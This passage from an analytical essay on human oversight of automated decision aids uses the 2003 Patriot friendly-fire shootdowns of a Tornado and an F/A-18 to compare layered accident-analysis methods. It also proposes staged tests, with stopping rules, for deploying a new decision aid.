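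The measure is less suitable for assigning blame. It describes an average over many decisions, while a court usually has to judge one. It also measures how well the system's output predicts a person's decisions, which is not quite the same as how much the system influenced them. If an expert never looks at the system's output, and both are right 99 per cent of the time and err independently, they will agree in about 98 per cent of cases. The measure then gives the expert a responsibility of only 0.14, even though the expert made every decision alone.

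A high score does not prove good oversight either, because a recruiter who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. If a regulator treated the score as a target, employers would have a reason to encourage recruiters to overrule the program even when it was right.

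## The layers applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches tracks, the radar's records of moving objects. A computer classifies each track, and in both cases it either misclassified an aircraft as a missile or reported a missile that did not exist. Several groups investigated the shootdowns, so the case can show how the layers work together and how far analysts agree.

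### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. As the pilot began his descent, at about 18,000 feet, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio query to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have replied automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

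On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last email home. The engineering psychologist John Hawley led the Army's human-factors assessment of both shootdowns. He wrote in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft instead.

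The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the other two of the 11 US engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

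### Seconds and task load

The RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but the board's is safer to use because Hawley offers his as an example of how quickly crews must respond to ballistic missiles, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

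In ten seconds, a crew can do little more than accept or reject the symbol. Given a minute, the crew might have radioed a neighbouring battery to ask whether anyone had a friendly aircraft in the area. The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A rule to hold fire until the last safe moment might therefore have saved the aircraft, though it would have put the battery at some risk if the symbol had represented a real missile.

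There is much less evidence about workload. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the track appeared, but nobody measured how busy they were. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's assessment, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. His description fits the research on vigilance, but it is about Patriot duty in general, not this crew.

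### Displays and classification rules

The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on many missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

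IFF could have corrected the mistake in two ways. The first was Mode 4, an encrypted signal. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The second was Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to get.

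A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy if friendly aircraft often fail to reply. Suppose that 1 in 100 tracks with a missile-like profile is a missile, that the rest are friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 2 per cent of the time, a track that doesn't reply has about a 34 per cent chance of being a missile. If they fail 20 per cent of the time, the chance is about 5 per cent. These rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. A crew should therefore have given a missing Mode 4 reply less weight.

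The evidence is strongest for this layer. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Narrower criteria, a set of Mode 1 codes or an IFF check after take-off might each have prevented the shootdown without requiring the crew to be more sceptical.

### Trust and its grounds

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had some reason to trust it, since the Army believed that Patriot had performed well against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that operator training and procedures did not include this information.

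Trust in Patriot should have depended on the type of track. Of the ten US engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, nine were against real ones. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was against the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows why Patriot's record against ballistic missiles did not justify trusting its anti-radiation missile classification. A table of test results for each type of track would have given crews a better basis for trust.

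There is moderate evidence that excessive trust contributed to the shootdowns. Investigators know what the Army taught the crews, but nobody measured the crews' trust beforehand. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have fired even if it had trusted the computer less, because the flight profile and the missing IFF reply both pointed to a missile.

### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

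In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation), Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely.

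The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the system was in when it shot down the Tornado, but it describes a crew that chose to fire. Afterwards, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to check again before a missile was fired. This created a new danger, because an order to make the launchers ready was now also an order to fire.

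Hawley believes that the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. But according to the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" because both batteries had reported an incoming missile. If Hawley is right, even a director who distrusted the track could have caused the launch by giving the same order, and a separate command to authorise firing would have helped. It might not have helped if the summary is right, because the staff then believed the track and meant to fire at it.

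### Training, staffing and culture

The RAF board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while the US Army's board criticised crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both can be true if the crew had completed its training but the standard was too low. The RAF board noted that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi threats or false alarms, and the Army's investigators complained of "rote drills". Practice with false tracks would have directly addressed the lack of training on false alarms.

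Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. He gives no figures for the two crews' experience, so this is weak evidence about either shootdown. A 2006 test offers some further evidence. The Army tried out new Patriot software and a larger coordination centre, partly because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft still happened far too often. But the test crews were also poorly trained, so the result cannot separate the effects of training from those of the software.

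Hawley describes the Army's culture as one of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The RAF board described the crews' training in nearly the same words. Culture may explain why the Army kept this training despite the test results and anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but it is not separate evidence of what the crews were thinking.

### Rules of engagement and accountability

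Patriot units had no general air-defence role in the war, but their rules of engagement let them fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. If an aircraft was wrongly classified as an anti-radiation missile, the crew was therefore also permitted to fire on it. The RAF board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. Requiring a second source of evidence when there was time to get it might have prevented the Tornado's loss.

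After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows. Luckily, no more missiles came, and no Patriots were launched again in the war.

US Central Command found no negligence by the Tornado crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile in flight. However, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the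 board's recommendation. These accounts contain no evidence that fear of blame influenced either decision to fire.

| Layer | Documented fact | Proposed causal link | Strength of evidence | Change that might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and task load | The Tornado crew had about a minute | They fired before the track changed | Good on time, almost none on workload | Hold fire until the last safe moment |
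| Displays and classification | Broad criteria, faulty aircraft IFF, no Mode 1 codes | The computer showed a missile and nothing contradicted it | Strong | Narrower criteria, Mode 1 codes, IFF check after take-off |
| Trust | The Army taught crews to trust the system and did not pass on known errors | Crews expected the symbol to be right | Moderate | Error rates for each type of track |
| Reliance and modes | Automatic mode with launchers on standby | An order to get ready caused a launch | Good on the sequence, disputed on intention | A separate command to authorise firing |
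| Training and staffing | Routine drills, few false alarms, inexperienced staff | Crews did not question unusual tracks | Moderate on training, weak on staffing | Practice with false tracks |
| Culture | The Army prized speed and trusted Patriot | Leaders left known problems unsolved | Weak | Investigation of every close call |
| Rules and accountability | Crews could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence | A wrong classification gave permission to fire | Strong on the rules, none on fear of blame | A second source of evidence where time allows |

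### More than too much trust

The layered account suggests several remedies that would work even if the crew's attitude stayed the same, whereas blaming the crew for trusting the machine too much suggests only a more sceptical crew. The layered account also explains why scepticism might have failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link of its own to battalion headquarters, no Mode 1 codes and a display showing an incoming missile, so even a sceptical operator would have had little evidence for holding fire.

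Applying the layers also shows how the two cases differ. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a real object that the computer had misclassified. The launch that hit the F/A-18 began with an object that did not exist, and its immediate trigger may have been a misunderstanding about modes. Training crews to question symbols would have been more relevant to the Tornado case than to the F/A-18 case.

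The outer layers add less to the explanation. Saying that Army culture encouraged trust mostly repeats the point that Army training taught it. Hawley's causal diagram begins with "undisciplined automation", which Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. That is a plausible history of the system, but it applies to all 11 engagements, including the nine successful ones. It is useful as an explanation only when it leads to a specific finding, such as Hawley's that the Army assumed operators would make up for misclassified tracks and never tested whether they could.

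### Do different analysts find the same causes?

Investigators can use several layered methods besides Rasmussen's AcciMap. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has fixed categories under four headings: unsafe acts, preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. STAMP, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. Its users ask what each controller was supposed to prevent, what feedback it received and where its model of the system was wrong.

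Analysts may disagree about how to classify the absence of Mode 1 codes. An HFACS user could call it a precondition, because the crew lacked information; a supervisory failure, because headquarters sent the battery into action without the codes; or an organisational failure, because the communications equipment arrived late. In STAMP, it is missing feedback. An AcciMap user could map all of these factors but would have to decide how many boxes to draw.

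Researchers test reliability by giving several analysts the same material and comparing their answers. Simple percentages can mislead, so they often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each label 80 of 100 findings "organisational" and agree on 70. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, which means their agreement is barely better than chance.

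In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested an Australian military version of HFACS at an air-traffic control unit. People who classified the same incidents often disagreed, on broad categories as well as detailed ones. The study tested only one version in one setting, and it does not show how reliable AcciMap or STAMP would be. Both produce diagrams, which are harder to compare than labels because two analysts may describe the same problem in different words or divide it into a different number of boxes.

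The Patriot investigations allow a rougher comparison. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board's public summary names or implies five of them on a fairly generous reading, though another reader might count four or six. The five are the software, the training, the isolated battery, the failure of IFF and the lack of safe routes for aircraft. The summary does not mention the rules of engagement, the missing Mode 1 codes or the misleading instructions to aircrew. The two boards also had different tasks, since the RAF board was explaining one loss and the Defense Science Board was assessing Patriot's performance in the whole war.

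In its news release, Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification solely to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. On the same day, the British defence minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). Investigators on both sides had shared their evidence, so the accounts differed mainly in what each side chose to emphasise.

Academic accounts also differ in emphasis. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Scott McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado includes a step on how the system moved towards a high-risk state over time. The accounts are compatible, but each points to a different remedy. To be persuasive, an analyst should therefore publish the evidence for each link and have a second person classify it without seeing the first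 person's answers.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in 1975. Accident investigators are especially prone to it because they know which of many signals mattered. Hawley sees an obvious example in the Army board's view that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile. The evidence may have existed, but the board had months to find it. A fairer test would mix the same data with data from real missile attacks and show it all to officers who didn't know the outcome.

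Hawley's explanation is less exposed to this bias than most, because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But a warning that a kind of error will happen, without saying when or how often, has a good chance of coming true eventually. Hawley accepts that his field can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing.

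Comparison cases are a bigger problem. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, and about 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. The Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the two shootdowns were roughly one in a million. Almost all the other observations occurred under the same training, culture and broad classification criteria.

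These shared conditions cannot explain why the crew fired on this Tornado and not on one of the thousands of other aircraft. The faulty IFF, the missing codes and the descent towards an isolated battery explain that better. The shared conditions may still have raised the overall risk, but to measure their effect, investigators need cases in which the conditions differed. For example, four other countries supplied 22 of the 62 batteries in the war, and both shootdowns involved US batteries. If every battery had been equally likely to make a mistake, there would still have been about a 42 per cent chance ((40 ÷ 62)²) of both shootdowns involving US batteries, so the fact that both did is almost no evidence about US training.

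Near misses would be more useful. The Register (2004) includes an account of a Raytheon representative running in and shouting "Don't shoot!", which may describe one. If the Army had logged every false track, analysts could have compared those that crews fired on with those they did not. For example, if isolated batteries had fired on 2 of 10 false tracks and connected batteries on none of 200, that would be good evidence that isolation mattered, though it would not rule out the effect of other differences between the batteries.

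A similar comparison is possible for the cruiser USS Gettysburg. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss in the same episode. The ship, crew and training were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why only one aircraft was lost.

### Testing a new decision aid before deployment

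The same layers can organise tests of a new decision aid, such as a program that classifies radar tracks. The order of the tests matters because a failure in an early one can make the later, more expensive ones pointless. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, argues that the risks of poorly calibrated trust in military AI are lowest in data analysis, higher in autonomous systems and highest in decision support. A program that only sorts images may need fewer tests than one that recommends an attack.

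| Order | Layer | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules and authority | Who may act on the advice or overrule it, and the highest acceptable risk of a serious error | Nobody has the authority, or nobody will set a limit |
| 2 | Automation | Error rates for each type of case, including cases with missing data | A type of case has no reliable test results, or produces more errors than operators could catch |
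| 3 | Task and workload | Time needed to check the advice, compared with time available at the busiest moments | Operators often run out of time |
| 4 | Joint performance | Share of planted errors that operators catch, and whether they know which mode is on | The catch rate is below the limit, or operators misjudge the mode |
| 5 | Trust and reliance | Expected accuracy for each type of case, and how often operators check | Operators trust weak and strong functions equally, even after training |
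| 6 | Organisation | The results of steps 3 to 5 with ordinary crews, shifts and training | Only specially prepared crews pass |
| 7 | Field conditions | Advice recorded during real work without anyone acting on it | Errors exceed the limit, or a new kind of serious error appears |

The people in charge should set the limits at step 1, before anyone has results to defend. Those limits and the number of errors the program makes then determine the required catch rate. Suppose a program will produce 20 false missile tracks in a month of fighting, and commanders accept at most a 10 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft in that month. If each false track is equally dangerous, the crew may miss no more than about 1 in 200.

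Proving that a crew is this good takes many tests. If the crew catches the error in all *n* planted cases, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After thirty perfect results, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and showing that it is below 1 in 200 takes about 600 perfect results. A developer who cannot run that many tests should reduce the number of false tracks or restrict what the program may do, instead of assuming that operators will catch the remaining errors.

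The planted cases should include surprises. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews with confusing scenarios that they are not told about in advance. Hawley reports that Patriot crews still made similar mistakes in later tests when events did not follow the script. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for planted cases, because operators who are new to a system may not know what they don't understand.

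Testing two groups of crews would make the results easier to interpret. A thoroughly trained group shows what the system can achieve, while a group with the usual training shows what it will achieve in service. If both groups fail, the designers need to change the system. If only the group with the usual training fails, the employer has to improve training before deployment, and the test should then use crews who have completed the new course.

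A decision to stop deployment can apply to only part of a system. Withdrawing Patriot in 2003 would have left troops exposed to ballistic missiles. A commander could have kept its defence against them and required confirmation before a crew fired on a supposed anti-radiation missile. Each function should therefore have its own test result, and a change to the software, the modes or the crew's training should lead to a new test of the functions it affects.

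Someone outside the project also needs the power to require action on test findings. After the 2006 software test, Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software barely addressed these problems. Army rules required the project's managers to submit a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but the independent evaluator could not require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.
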